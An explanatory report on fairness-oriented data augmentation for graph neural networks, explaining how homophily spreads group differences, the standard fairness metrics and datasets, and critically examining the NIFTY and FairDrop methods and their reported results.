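# Fair data augmentation for graph learning: changing edges and features to reduce bias in node classification

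## How graph learning carries group differences into predictions

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as the users of a social network or bank clients with similar accounts. It represents each item by repeatedly combining the item's own data with data from its neighbours, the items it is linked to. The neighbours' data often makes predictions more accurate, but it can also make them differ more between groups such as men and women, because people tend to be linked to others in their own group. This can happen even when the model is not given group membership. Fair data augmentation methods add or remove links, or blank out some of each item's data, so that a model trained on the altered graph gives the groups more similar predictions.

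### Nodes, edges and layers

In *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) turned a German dataset of 1,000 bank clients into a graph. Each client is a node with 27 features, such as the size of the loan. An edge joins two clients when the similarity of their features reaches 80% of the maximum, which gives 22,242 edges and an average of about 44 neighbours per client. The bank knows the label (good or bad credit risk) of some clients, and the task, node classification, is to predict the label of the others.

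A GNN works in layers. In each layer every node gets a message from each of its neighbours, an aggregation step averages or sums the messages, and an update step combines the result with what the node already had. In the first layer the messages are the neighbours' features. In the second they already contain information from the neighbours' own neighbours. The end product is a list of numbers for each node, its representation, from which a classifier predicts the label. Kose and Shen (2022), in *Fair Node Representation Learning via Adaptive Data Augmentation*, write the averaging version as

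z_i = (1/d_i) · Σ h_j,

where the sum runs over the d_i neighbours of node i (they count the node itself as one) and h_j is neighbour j's representation from the layer below. The layer then multiplies z_i by a matrix of learned weights and applies a nonlinear function. GNN designs differ largely in how they aggregate. GCN weights neighbours according to how many links they have, GIN sums them, and GraphSAGE works with a sample of them. The fairness literature calls the design to which it adds a method the backbone.

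### Groups, links and homophily

The sensitive attribute, s, defines the groups a method sets out to protect, such as gender in German Credit. In this report, s has two values unless stated otherwise. Other features may reveal s, and Kose and Shen note that these proxy features lead to bias even if training never uses s. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, add edges as a second source of bias. An edge is within-group if its two nodes have the same value of s and between-group if they do not. When most edges are within-group, aggregation gives each node information mainly from its own group.

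In *FMP*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) measure this tendency with two numbers. Sensitive homophily is the share of edges that connect nodes with the same s, and label homophily is the share that connect nodes with the same label. Both are easy to compute on a small invented graph of ten bank clients.

| Client | Group | True risk | Predicted | Predicted with s flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
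| A | man | good | good | good |
| B | man | good | good | good |
| C | man | good | good | bad |
| D | man | good | bad | bad |
| E | man | bad | good | good |
| F | woman | good | good | good |
| G | woman | good | good | good |
| H | woman | good | bad | good |
| I | woman | good | bad | good |
| J | woman | bad | bad | bad |

The ten edges are A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, F–G, G–H, H–I, I–J, C–H and E–I. Only the last two join a man to a woman, so sensitive homophily is 0.8. Three edges (D–E, I–J and E–I) join a good risk to a bad one, so label homophily is 0.7.

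### Three measures of unfairness

The same ten clients show how the field scores a model. The statistical parity gap, ΔSP, is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions:

ΔSP = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|,

where ŷ is the prediction and 1 stands for the positive label, here a good risk. The model rates four of the five men as good risks and two of the five women, so ΔSP is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap, ΔEO, is the same difference among nodes whose true label is positive. Four men are truly good risks and the model recognises three of them; four women are, and it recognises two. ΔEO is therefore 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

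Agarwal and colleagues added a third measure, which they call the unfairness score (here, the flip rate). It is the share of test nodes whose prediction changes when only their own s changes. In the table, the predictions for C, H and I change, so the flip rate is 30%.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If s is not an input, flipping it changes no predictions, so the flip rate is zero however large ΔSP is. A perfect predictor has a ΔEO of zero, but its ΔSP equals the difference between the groups' true rates. In the example, four fifths of each group are good risks, so the whole 40-point gap comes from the model's errors.

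### The datasets

Most experiments in this field use some of the same six graphs. Agarwal and colleagues built three of them from ordinary tables by linking similar people. German Credit is the graph of bank clients described above. Credit Defaulter links 30,000 credit-card users by the similarity of their spending and payment patterns; s is age (over 25 or not), and the task is to predict who will default on a payment. Recidivism, which some papers call Bail, links 18,876 defendants released on bail by US state courts between 1990 and 2009 by the similarity of their criminal records and demographics; s is race, and the task is to predict who is likely to commit a crime after release. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) criticize these three graphs in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* because the edges repeat information that the features already contain.

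Dai and Wang assembled the other three datasets, whose links come from social networks. Pokec-z covers 67,797 users of the Slovak network Pokec in one province, Zilinsky according to *FairSample* (2024). Its s is the region where a user lives, and its label is the user's field of work. Pokec-n is its counterpart for 66,569 users in Nitriansky province. NBA links 403 basketball players through their relationships on Twitter. Its s separates US from overseas players, and its label is whether a player earns more than the median salary.

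On Pokec-z, Dai and Wang counted 842,961 within-group edges out of 882,765, a sensitive homophily of 95.5%. Pokec-n has 95.7% and NBA 73.4%. Some of this would arise by chance, because the groups are unequal in size. Random links would put about 54% of Pokec-z's edges and about 61% of NBA's within groups, so the NBA network is much less segregated than it appears from the raw figure. Label homophily is far lower. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, measured 0.59 on smaller samples of both Pokec graphs and 0.51 on NBA. For German Credit, *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives 0.59 for the label and 0.81 for gender. In all four graphs, two linked people are more likely to share a group than a label.

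### What averaging does to a group difference

We can work out why homophily matters using a single feature. Suppose its mean is μ₀ in one group and μ₁ in the other, with a gap g = μ₁ − μ₀, and its standard deviation within each group is σ. Every node has d neighbours, and a share q of them belongs to the other group.

After one round of averaging, a node in the first group has an expected value of (1−q)μ₀ + qμ₁, and a node in the second (1−q)μ₁ + qμ₀. Subtracting one from the other leaves (1−2q)g, so the gap between the groups has become smaller. But the average of d independent values also scatters less, with standard deviation σ/√d. How well a classifier can tell the groups apart depends on the gap relative to the scatter, and this standardized gap goes from g/σ to

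(1−2q)√d · g/σ.

With 16 neighbours, one of them from the other group, the gap shrinks to 0.875g and the scatter to a quarter of its original size, so the standardized gap grows by a factor of 3.5.

Suppose that g starts at half of σ, the groups are equally large, and the values follow bell curves. Guessing a person's group from the feature, with a cut-off midway between the two means, is right about 60% of the time before averaging and 81% after. A classifier that gives a positive prediction to everyone above that cut-off has a ΔSP of 20 percentage points before averaging and 62 after. Averaging causes this increase by removing individual variation that obscured s, without adding any information about s.

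The factor falls as more neighbours come from the other group. For a node with 16 neighbours, it is 3 when two are from the other group, 2 when four are, 1 when six are and zero when eight are. Beyond eight, it is negative. At twelve it is −2, so the groups are as far apart as they were at four, but in reverse order. Adding too many between-group edges can therefore separate the groups again.

The factor also depends on the number of neighbours. Removing half of the 16 edges at random, which keeps q the same on average, lowers the factor from 3.5 to about 2.5. Removing eight within-group edges instead, and keeping the one between-group edge, lowers it to 2.1. About three quarters of that second improvement would have come from having fewer neighbours, whatever their group.

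Several papers derive the same quantities in other ways. Jiang and colleagues assume a random graph with normally distributed features and ask when aggregation raises an upper bound on the information that the features carry about s. Their sufficient condition corresponds to (1−2q)²d > 1, which is the condition for the factor above to exceed 1 in size. They conclude that a tendency to link within groups has to be strong enough to raise the bound, and that the required strength falls as the graph gets denser. They offer this as a correction to the belief that any such tendency makes bias worse. *FairSIN* (2024) traces the leak of group information to the difference between the groups' features and to the probability of a same-group neighbour minus that of an other-group neighbour, which is 1−2q. It concludes that one can change either the edges or the features to reduce the leak. Kose and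 Shen's upper bound on the correlation with s also contains a feature gap and a term for the mix of edges.

### The label signal gains too

Aggregation exposes group membership, but it can also make the label easier to predict, so removing it can reduce accuracy. The same arithmetic applies to both. If the two classes are good and bad credit risks, and a share q of each node's d neighbours has the other label, averaging over the neighbours multiplies the standardized difference between the classes by (1−2q)√d.

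Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021) analysed this setting in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*. In their model, nodes of the same class are more likely to be linked than nodes of different classes. Averaging multiplies the distance between the class means by the difference of the two link probabilities divided by their sum, which equals 1−2q, and divides the variance by the number of neighbours. They proved that a linear boundary can then separate classes whose means are roughly √d times closer together than it could without the graph. They also warn that averaging can hurt when the links are noisy and the features are clean.

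Deleting edges therefore removes label signal too, and how much depends on which edges are deleted. On the Pokec-n sample of Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, the factor is about 0.91√d for region and 0.18√d for field of work, the label. By this calculation, averaging sharpens the regional difference for anyone with two or more neighbours, but sharpens the label difference only for people with more than about 30. The calculation underestimates how much neighbours help predict the label. Dai and Wang found that a GCN classified Pokec-n users with 70.5% accuracy, against 63.1% for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only each node's own features. Neighbours' features presumably also help in ways that don't depend on the neighbours' labels, which the calculation leaves out.

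### Where the calculation stops holding

The factor depends on features being independent across nodes given their groups, and on d and q being the same for every node. If the two groups have different shares, q₀ and q₁, the gap becomes (1−q₀−q₁)g. A term of this form appears in the proofs of *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*. Summing instead of averaging makes no difference if all nodes have the same number of neighbours, because it multiplies both the gap and the scatter by d.

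The independence assumption matters more. In *EDITS*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2022) generated two graphs, each with 500 men and 500 women. In the first, the groups' feature means differed by three standard deviations and the edges were independent of gender. Aggregation brought the groups closer, as the formula implies for q = ½. In the second, men and women drew their features from the same distribution, so g was zero and the formula would give no gap. But the men with the highest feature values formed one tightly linked community and the women with the lowest values formed another, and after aggregation the two groups' distributions differed. A graph can thus create a group difference that was not in the features if its links depend jointly on the features and s.

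A second layer does not simply repeat the √d gain, because two neighbours often share neighbours of their own, so their averages are no longer independent. *Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions* (2024) proves that, for the label signal under a modified form of aggregation, each round cuts the classification error by a constant factor up to a saturation point. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an edge's effect on the outcome depends on more than sensitive homophily. It prioritises within-group edges that touch well-connected nodes or belong to triangles, since repeated aggregation passes through them more often.

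### Does it happen in real graphs?

Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, tested the mechanism on Pokec-z. They trained a two-layer GCN and an MLP of the same size to predict users' field of work, without region as an input. The two models differed only in the GCN's use of aggregation. They then froze the first layer of each and trained a simple classifier to guess a user's region from that layer's output. The classifier put everyone in the larger region when it used the MLP's output, but with the GCN's output it did much better on users whose neighbours came mostly from the smaller region.

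The exposed group signal affects the predictions only if the classifier on top puts weight on it. Dai and Wang's measurements suggest that it does. In their tests, the GCN had a ΔSP of 9.9 points on Pokec-z and 9.6 on Pokec-n, compared with 3.8 and 3.3 for the MLP. Its ΔEO was also higher, at 9.1 compared with 2.2 on Pokec-z and 12.8 compared with 7.1 on Pokec-n. The label itself hardly depends on region. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.03 for their samples, which amounts to a difference of about three points in the true rates, or roughly a third of the GCN's ΔSP.

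Qian and colleagues later found a milder effect when they reran the comparison with wider tuning and picked the fairest stage of training among those with nearly the best accuracy. ΔSP was 2.8 points for the MLP and 4.8 for the GCN on Pokec-z, and 6.6 and 7.8 on Pokec-n. On NBA, the GCN had a lower ΔSP than the MLP (2.0 against 4.0) but a higher ΔEO. The GCN still had the higher ΔSP on both Pokec graphs, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on how one trains and selects the model.

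### Three places to intervene

Augmentation here means training on altered copies of the graph, called views, which are often generated anew in every round. Typical alterations are edge dropout, which removes edges at random, and feature masking, which sets chosen features to zero. The original graph doesn't change, so if the trained model makes its predictions on that graph, q and d don't change either. The benefit then has to come from weights that rely less on the group signal after training.

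A permanent repair changes q, d or g directly. EDITS, the main example, computes new features and edges once, before any GNN is trained on the data, and every backbone can then use the result.

Other methods leave the data unchanged and modify the loss (the quantity that training minimises) or the model. FairGNN, which Dai and Wang introduced in the same paper as their measurements, trains a second network to guess s from the representations and trains the GNN to make that network fail. Jiang and colleagues build a fairness term into the aggregation step. Some methods fall between the two approaches. BeMap samples each node's neighbours so that both groups are about equally represented, which pushes q towards one half inside the model without altering the stored graph. NIFTY, by Agarwal and colleagues, trains on altered copies of the graph, but it also adds a term to the loss and rescales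 the model's weights.

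## NIFTY: training against noise and a flipped sensitive attribute

NIFTY is short for "unifying fairness and stability". A stable model gives almost the same output when small random errors enter a node's features or links. Under the definition Agarwal and colleagues adopt, a fair model gives the same output when only a node's sensitive attribute changes. Both definitions require the output to change little or not at all when the input changes, so one training procedure can enforce them together. NIFTY, which works with any GNN backbone, makes altered copies of the graph and trains the GNN to give each node the same representation in the copies as in the original.

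### The three alterations

NIFTY alters the data in three ways, anew in every round of training. It selects each feature other than s with a probability of 10%, or two or three of the 26 for a German Credit client, and adds normally distributed noise to it. It deletes each edge with a probability of 0.1%. It also flips s, which swaps every client's recorded gender but leaves their loan, account and neighbours unchanged.

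Only flipping the sensitive attribute takes groups into account. Noise is no more likely to alter a proxy for that attribute than a feature unrelated to it. Edge dropout removes within-group and between-group edges at the same rate, so the mix of neighbours stays the same on average. (FairDrop, a later method, removes more within-group edges.) The dropout also removes very few edges. In German Credit it removes about 22 of the 22,242, and about 96% of clients keep all their neighbours. Averaging over d neighbours strengthens the group signal in proportion to √d, so losing 0.1% of the edges weakens that signal by only 0.05%.

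### Making the copies agree

The GNN computes a representation z for each node from the original graph and a representation z̃ for the same node from an altered copy. A further layer, t, transforms one of them to match the other. The similarity loss, averaged over nodes, is

L_s = ½ · [D(t(z), sg(z̃)) + D(t(z̃), sg(z))],

where D is the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction. The abbreviation sg stands for stop-gradient: when training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, it treats the vector inside sg(·) as a fixed target. Researchers call this design Siamese, because the same network processes both versions of the graph. Without the stop-gradient, such a network can drift towards giving every node the same representation, which makes the loss zero and is useless for classification.

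NIFTY minimizes L_s together with the ordinary classification loss L_c, which penalizes wrong labels:

L = (1 − λ) · L_c + λ · L_s.

A larger λ puts more weight on agreement and less on correct labels. Agarwal and colleagues set it to 0.6.

The effect of the flip is easiest to see in a GNN with a single layer, the kind used in all the paper's experiments. It can put weight on a node's own s and on its neighbours' s. Nodes differ in the mix of their neighbours, so the flip can leave the output nearly unchanged at every node only if both weights are close to zero. Training on the flip therefore pushes the GNN towards the model it would be if trained without s. It puts no pressure on the weights of proxy features, because their values are identical in both copies. The noise does put pressure on those weights, but also on the weights of every other feature.

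### Normalizing the self-weights

NIFTY changes the GNN itself as well. Agarwal and colleagues write a layer as

h_u(new) = φ(W_a · h_u + W_n · Σ h_v),

where h_u is the node's own representation, the sum runs over its neighbours v, and φ is a nonlinear function that never enlarges differences. W_a holds the self-weights and W_n the neighbour weights. The spectral norm of a matrix, ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In each round of training, NIFTY divides W_a by its spectral norm, so that a change in the node's own data cannot grow on its way through W_a. It leaves W_n as it is.

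### What the theorems establish

Two theorems are meant to show that this normalization makes the representations stable and fair. Let b_u be the list of node u's features and links. Theorem 1 states that a change in b_u moves the node's representation by at most the size of that change times the product of the self-weights' spectral norms across all K layers, ‖W_a¹‖ · … · ‖W_aᴷ‖. Theorem 2 applies this bound to flipping the sensitive attribute s. The flip only changes s from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the change in b_u has size 1 and the bound is the product of the norms.

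The proof compares a layer's output before and after the alteration. Part of the difference comes through W_a from the node's own data, and part comes through W_n from its neighbours. The proof drops the neighbours' part on the grounds that dropout removes very few edges. This is loose even for stability, because a node that does lose an edge loses a neighbour's whole message. The omission is more serious for fairness, because NIFTY's algorithm flips s for every node, which changes the neighbours' messages even if no edge disappears. *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2022) also describes the algorithm as flipping s for every node.

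In German Credit, a client close to the average has 44 neighbours, 36 of the same gender and 8 of the other. Flipping everyone's s changes the client's own s by 1 and the sum of its neighbours' s by 28. If the layer gives s the same weight in W_a and W_n, the part that the proof drops is therefore 28 times as large as the part it keeps. If the layer averages over neighbours instead of summing, the ratio is still 0.64. NIFTY does not normalize W_n, so the weight on s in W_n has no limit.

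Read literally, Theorem 2 covers flipping s for node u alone. The neighbours' part is then zero in a one-layer network, so the theorem holds for the networks in the experiments. With two layers the bound can fail, because u's new s reaches its neighbours in the first layer and returns to u in the second.

Even where it holds, the theorem guarantees little. Normalization makes every ‖W_a‖ equal to 1, so the limit is 1, not 0. A one-layer GNN that copies s into its representation and ignores everything else has self-weights with a norm of 1 and neighbour weights of zero. It satisfies Theorem 2, yet a classifier on top could predict from s alone and have a flip rate of 100%. The proof doesn't use the similarity loss, so the same limit would apply with λ = 0. Normalization would also raise the limit for a network whose self-weights started with norms below 1. *Stable Fair Graph Representation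 Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) continues the general approach, deriving a tight bound of this kind for fair GNNs that use adversarial training to mask features.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that if the representations are fair, so is any classifier that uses them. This follows almost immediately if "fair" means that flipping s leaves z unchanged, because every function of z is then unchanged too. But their proof takes "fair" to mean that z carries no information about s, which is a much stronger property. Nobody could then guess s from z better than chance, and ΔSP would have to be zero. Their own results show that the first property does not guarantee the second. On German Credit, NIFTY with GraphSAGE had a flip rate of 0.00 and a ΔSP of 6.10.

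### Results on three datasets

The experiments covered German Credit, Recidivism and Credit Defaulter, with five backbones and five runs of each. The backbones were GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE, Infomax, which learns representations that preserve information about the whole graph, and JK (Jumping Knowledge), which combines the outputs of different layers. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive node above a random negative one, so 50% is chance level. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of positives that the model identifies). All values are in percentages or percentage points, with the result without NIFTY given first.

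| Dataset | Backbone | Flip rate | ΔSP | AUROC | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | GCN | 21.36 → 1.12 | 41.94 → 15.08 | 74.00 → 70.32 | 80.05 → 81.98 |
| | GIN | 8.40 → 0.08 | 14.85 → 4.39 | 72.69 → 69.46 | 82.62 → 82.77 |
| | GraphSAGE | 8.40 → 0.00 | 23.79 → 6.10 | 74.54 → 70.54 | 81.15 → 78.14 |
| | Infomax | 16.16 → 1.04 | 36.79 → 9.25 | 67.98 → 72.01 | 72.70 → 81.98 |
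| | JK | 9.12 → 0.08 | 20.12 → 4.98 | 71.49 → 70.42 | 80.88 → 81.25 |
| Recidivism | GCN | 9.02 → 0.84 | 8.49 → 3.16 | 86.52 → 81.40 | 77.50 → 69.24 |
| | GIN | 12.40 → 1.09 | 9.91 → 6.57 | 81.32 → 84.28 | 70.97 → 72.07 |
| | GraphSAGE | 6.39 → 0.46 | 1.82 → 6.43 | 91.29 → 92.43 | 81.58 → 82.08 |
| | Infomax | 6.34 → 0.56 | 7.41 → 4.04 | 89.24 → 79.67 | 80.11 → 67.77 |
| | JK | 4.20 → 0.64 | 7.60 → 4.28 | 88.60 → 81.73 | 79.61 → 70.20 |
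| Credit Defaulter | GCN | 2.04 → 0.63 | 10.76 → 12.40 | 72.97 → 71.92 | 82.02 → 81.99 |
| | GIN | 14.89 → 0.59 | 13.48 → 4.93 | 73.71 → 71.28 | 82.04 → 84.97 |
| | GraphSAGE | 12.04 → 0.35 | 15.66 → 12.65 | 75.19 → 73.27 | 82.78 → 83.64 |
| | Infomax | 4.87 → 0.09 | 14.57 → 11.83 | 74.17 → 71.86 | 82.58 → 81.70 |
| | JK | 6.03 → 0.02 | 12.70 → 11.77 | 73.80 → 72.07 | 82.70 → 81.78 |

NIFTY lowered the flip rate in all 15 cases, by an average of 92% according to Agarwal and colleagues. In all 15, it also lowered the share of predictions that change when noise is added to the features, by an average of 61%.

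ΔSP fell in 13 of the 15 cases, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the dataset. Averaged over the five backbones, ΔSP went from 27.5 points to 8.0 on German Credit, from 7.0 to 4.9 on Recidivism and from 13.4 to 10.7 on Credit Defaulter. It rose in the other two cases. The increase for GCN on Credit Defaulter is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the plain GCN (5.21 points), but the increase for GraphSAGE on Recidivism, from 1.82 to 6.43, is far larger than the variation between runs of either model.

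Agarwal and colleagues summarize these results as an average reduction of 43.56% in ΔSP and 34.70% in ΔEO. Counting every increase in these gaps as zero change reproduces both figures exactly. With the increases included, the average reductions are 25.7% and 23.3%. Most of the difference comes from GraphSAGE on Recidivism, where ΔSP rose by 253% from a low starting value.

### The cost in predictive performance

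The paper's claim that NIFTY improves fairness without sacrificing predictive performance is true for only some backbones. AUROC fell in 12 of the 15 cases, and the average change over all 15 was a loss of 2.3 points. On Credit Defaulter, the losses were between 1 and 2.5 points, which may be acceptable. On Recidivism, GIN and GraphSAGE gained slightly, but GCN lost 5.1 points of AUROC and 8.3 of F1, JK lost 6.9 and 9.4, and Infomax lost 9.6 and 12.3.

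F1 is a poor measure of performance on German Credit, although it rose for four of the five backbones and makes the results look better than AUROC does. Because 700 of the 1,000 clients are good risks, a classifier that labels everyone a good risk has a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8235. Its flip rate, ΔSP and ΔEO are all zero. The code page of Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik lists a run of NIFTY with GCN that also had an F1 of 0.8235 and a flip rate of zero. Its ΔSP was 1.0 point, so it did not give everyone the same label. Its AUROC was 0.7205, compared with 0.7605 for the plain GCN in a matching run, so it could still rank clients, though less well than the plain GCN.

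Part of the loss may come from the choice of λ. With GIN on German Credit, Agarwal and colleagues found that λ = 0.1 cut the flip rate by 94%. Values between 0.1 and 0.5 made predictions almost insensitive to flips and noise without hurting performance. Their main experiments used 0.6, above that range.

The ablation, in which they removed one component at a time, points to the normalization as a bigger cause. They ran it with GCN on Recidivism:

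| Version | AUROC | F1 | Flip rate | ΔSP | ΔEO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GCN | 86.52 | 77.50 | 9.02 | 8.49 | 5.93 |
| Normalization only | 80.02 | 67.51 | 2.61 | 5.86 | 4.65 |
| Similarity loss only | 84.83 | 76.15 | 1.64 | 4.29 | 3.48 |
| Full NIFTY | 81.40 | 69.24 | 0.84 | 3.16 | 2.99 |

The similarity loss alone accounted for about 90% of the total fall in the flip rate and almost 80% of the fall in ΔSP, while lowering AUROC by 1.7 points and F1 by 1.4. Adding the normalization reduced the flip rate by another 0.8 points and ΔSP by another 1.1, but also lowered AUROC by a further 3.4 points and F1 by 6.9. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that both components are necessary, though a user who cares about accuracy could reasonably leave out the normalization. Results without it varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.74 points for F1, and the ablation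 covers only one backbone on one dataset. The ablation also removes the similarity loss as a whole, so it does not separate the effect of the flip from that of the noise and missing edges.

### Comparison with two other methods

Agarwal and colleagues compared NIFTY with FairGNN, both on GCN, and with RobustGCN, which is designed to withstand tampering with the graph. On German Credit, NIFTY's ΔSP of 15.08 was well below FairGNN's 38.12 and RobustGCN's 25.78. On Credit Defaulter, RobustGCN had almost the same ΔSP as NIFTY (12.41 against 12.40) and a slightly higher AUROC, although it was not designed for fairness.

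Qian and colleagues found that the comparison with FairGNN was flawed because Agarwal and colleagues used different rules to choose one model from the series that each training run produces. They chose the NIFTY model with the lowest validation loss and the FairGNN model with the highest AUROC. FairGNN's own code picks the fairest model among those above an accuracy threshold. When Qian and colleagues trained NIFTY with GCN on German Credit, ΔSP was 8.16 with the lowest-loss rule, 5.55 with the highest-AUROC rule and 2.58 with FairGNN's rule. Because the selection rule alone changed ΔSP threefold, it is hard to attribute a gap between two methods to the methods themselves. When Qian and colleagues used one rule for everything, FairGNN had a lower ΔSP than NIFTY on German Credit, and on the other two graphs a plain MLP beat NIFTY on both AUROC and ΔSP.

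### A flip rate of zero and a gap of 38 points

Agarwal and colleagues reported no flip rate for FairGNN in the comparison because that model does not take s as an input. Its flip rate is therefore zero, a perfect score on NIFTY's main fairness measure, even though its ΔSP on German Credit is 38 points.

The gap comes from the other features and from the neighbours. Suppose that women in the data tend to ask for smaller loans, and that a model rates small loans as good risks. Flipping a client's gender doesn't change the loan, so the rating stays the same, but women as a group still get better ratings. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, removed s and the three features most correlated with it and trained a GCN on the rest. Without s as an input, the model would have had a flip rate of zero on both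 datasets they reported, German Credit and Credit Defaulter. ΔSP dropped from 35.17 to 11.39 on German Credit, but only from 12.86 to 12.00 on Credit Defaulter.

Deleting s is the simplest way to keep predictions from changing when s is flipped, so it is an obvious baseline for NIFTY. Merchant and Castillo (2023), in *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, tried it with three backbones on four datasets. ΔSP fell in nine of the twelve cases, as many as with NIFTY. But with GCN on Credit Defaulter, deleting s raised ΔSP from 2.5 to 6.2 points. AUROC also fell from 0.720 to 0.681, so the model may have trained badly.

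Removing s can also make things worse in another way. Agarwal and colleagues call their criterion counterfactual fairness, a term from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017). Under that paper's definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would be the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership influences changed accordingly. Checking this requires a causal model. One infers the person's hidden characteristics from the data, changes s, recomputes whatever depends on s, and compares the predictions.

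One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. In a simple version, let U be both a driver's aggressiveness and the accident risk, let s be 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else, and let the taste for red be X = U + s. Setting prices by X overcharges the group by 1. The insurer can instead use X − s, which equals U, to charge everyone according to risk.

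NIFTY's flip changes s and holds X fixed. The unfair price, X, passes because it stays the same, while the fair price, X − s, fails because it changes by 1. Training on the flip would push a model from the fair price towards the unfair one. ΔSP would rank the two correctly here, because aggressiveness does not differ between the groups.

Flipping s gives the right answer only if s does not influence the other features or the links. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic, and Ma and colleagues give the example that race can affect whom people know and where they live. Later methods therefore look for counterfactuals in which other features and links can differ too. Still, the survey *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) describes the flip rate as the usual way to measure counterfactual fairness on graphs.

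The flip rate also doesn't show the direction of the changes. In the invented example of ten bank clients, the rating of client C, a man, went from good to bad when his gender was flipped, and the ratings of clients H and I, both women, went from bad to good. All three changes show the same preference for men, but the flip rate would still be 30% if one of them had gone the other way. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a pair of rates that count the two directions separately. In the bank example, two of the four clients with a bad rating would switch to good (50%), and one of the six with a good rating would switch to bad (17%).

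Ma and colleagues tested NIFTY on a synthetic graph designed to violate the flip's assumption. In this graph of 2,000 nodes, s shifts the other features, makes links within a group slightly more likely, and affects the labels of a node's neighbours. Because they had written these rules, they could work out how the graph would change with s. They set s to 1 for none, half or all of the nodes, recomputed the features and links, and measured the share of predictions that changed. This share was 10.1% for the plain GCN and 20.8% for NIFTY with GCN. ΔSP also rose, from 6.0 to 19.9 points, though with a standard deviation of 10.6 points between runs. With GraphSAGE, NIFTY slightly lowered both measures.

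On Recidivism and Credit Defaulter, Ma and colleagues had to estimate the causal rules from the data. On these datasets, NIFTY with GCN did reduce the share of changed predictions, from 13.2% to 3.1% on Recidivism and from 4.2% to 0.4% on Credit Defaulter. ΔSP on Credit Defaulter only fell from 10.8 to 10.6 points.

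## FairDrop: removing more links within groups than between them

NIFTY deletes about one edge in a thousand, regardless of which nodes the edge connects. In *FairDrop*, Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021) delete at least half of the edges in a typical social network, removing within-group edges more often than between-group ones. They reason that homophily leads a model to treat members of a group alike, so training on better-mixed copies of the graph should weaken this tendency.

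### The algorithm

FairDrop makes a new copy of the graph in every epoch (one pass of training over the data). It starts with a mask M, a table with one entry for each pair of nodes:

m_ij = 1 if s_i ≠ s_j, and 0 otherwise.

The mask works in the same way for two groups or for seven.

FairDrop then randomizes the mask using randomized response, a technique from survey research. A person asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. The answer is true three times out of four (Spinelli and colleagues write two out of three), but the interviewer can't know whether any particular answer is true. Similarly, FairDrop leaves each mask entry unchanged with probability ½ + δ and flips it with probability ½ − δ, where δ lies between 0 and ½. The procedure with two fair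 coins corresponds to δ = 0.25, the value used in the paper's main experiments.

Finally, FairDrop multiplies the randomized mask, entry by entry, with the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. This keeps the edges whose mask entry is 1 and adds no new ones. FairDrop therefore keeps each between-group edge with probability ½ + δ and each within-group edge with probability ½ − δ. At δ = 0, every edge has a 50% chance of being kept, which is ordinary edge dropout. At δ = ½, FairDrop removes all within-group edges and keeps all between-group edges.

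The model trains on this copy for one epoch, then on a new copy for the next. This takes hardly more computation than ordinary edge dropout. For data with several sensitive attributes, Spinelli and colleagues suggest building one mask per attribute and alternating between them, though they concede this may not be the best solution.

### Fewer edges as well as a different mix

In a graph with 20 within-group edges for every between-group edge, close to the mix in Pokec-z, between-group edges make up 4.8% of the total. With δ = 0.25, FairDrop keeps three quarters of the between-group edges and one quarter of the within-group edges. Out of every 21 edges, this leaves an average of 0.75 between groups and 5 within them, so the between-group share rises to 13%. But only 27% of all edges remain, compared with 50% under the unbiased dropout that Spinelli and colleagues use as a control.

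FairDrop keeps a share of ½ − δ(1 − 2q) of the edges, where q is the between-group share in the original graph. When most edges are within groups, raising δ increases the between-group share of the remaining edges and also removes more edges.

Thinning alone also lowers (1 − 2q)√d, the factor by which averaging multiplies the standardized gap between the groups. For a node with 16 neighbours, one of them from the other group, the factor is 3.5. If the node keeps only four neighbours and the mix stays the same, the factor drops to 1.75. If one of the four is from the other group, it drops to 1.0, so most of the reduction comes from having fewer neighbours.

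The same calculation for a node with 20 neighbours from its own group and one from the other, based on the average number of surviving edges, gives:

| Treatment | Neighbours left | Other-group share | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | 4.8% | 4.1 |
| Random dropout of half the edges | 10.5 | 4.8% | 2.9 |
| Random dropout of as many edges as FairDrop removes | 5.75 | 4.8% | 2.2 |
| FairDrop, δ = 0.25 | 5.75 | 13.0% | 1.8 |

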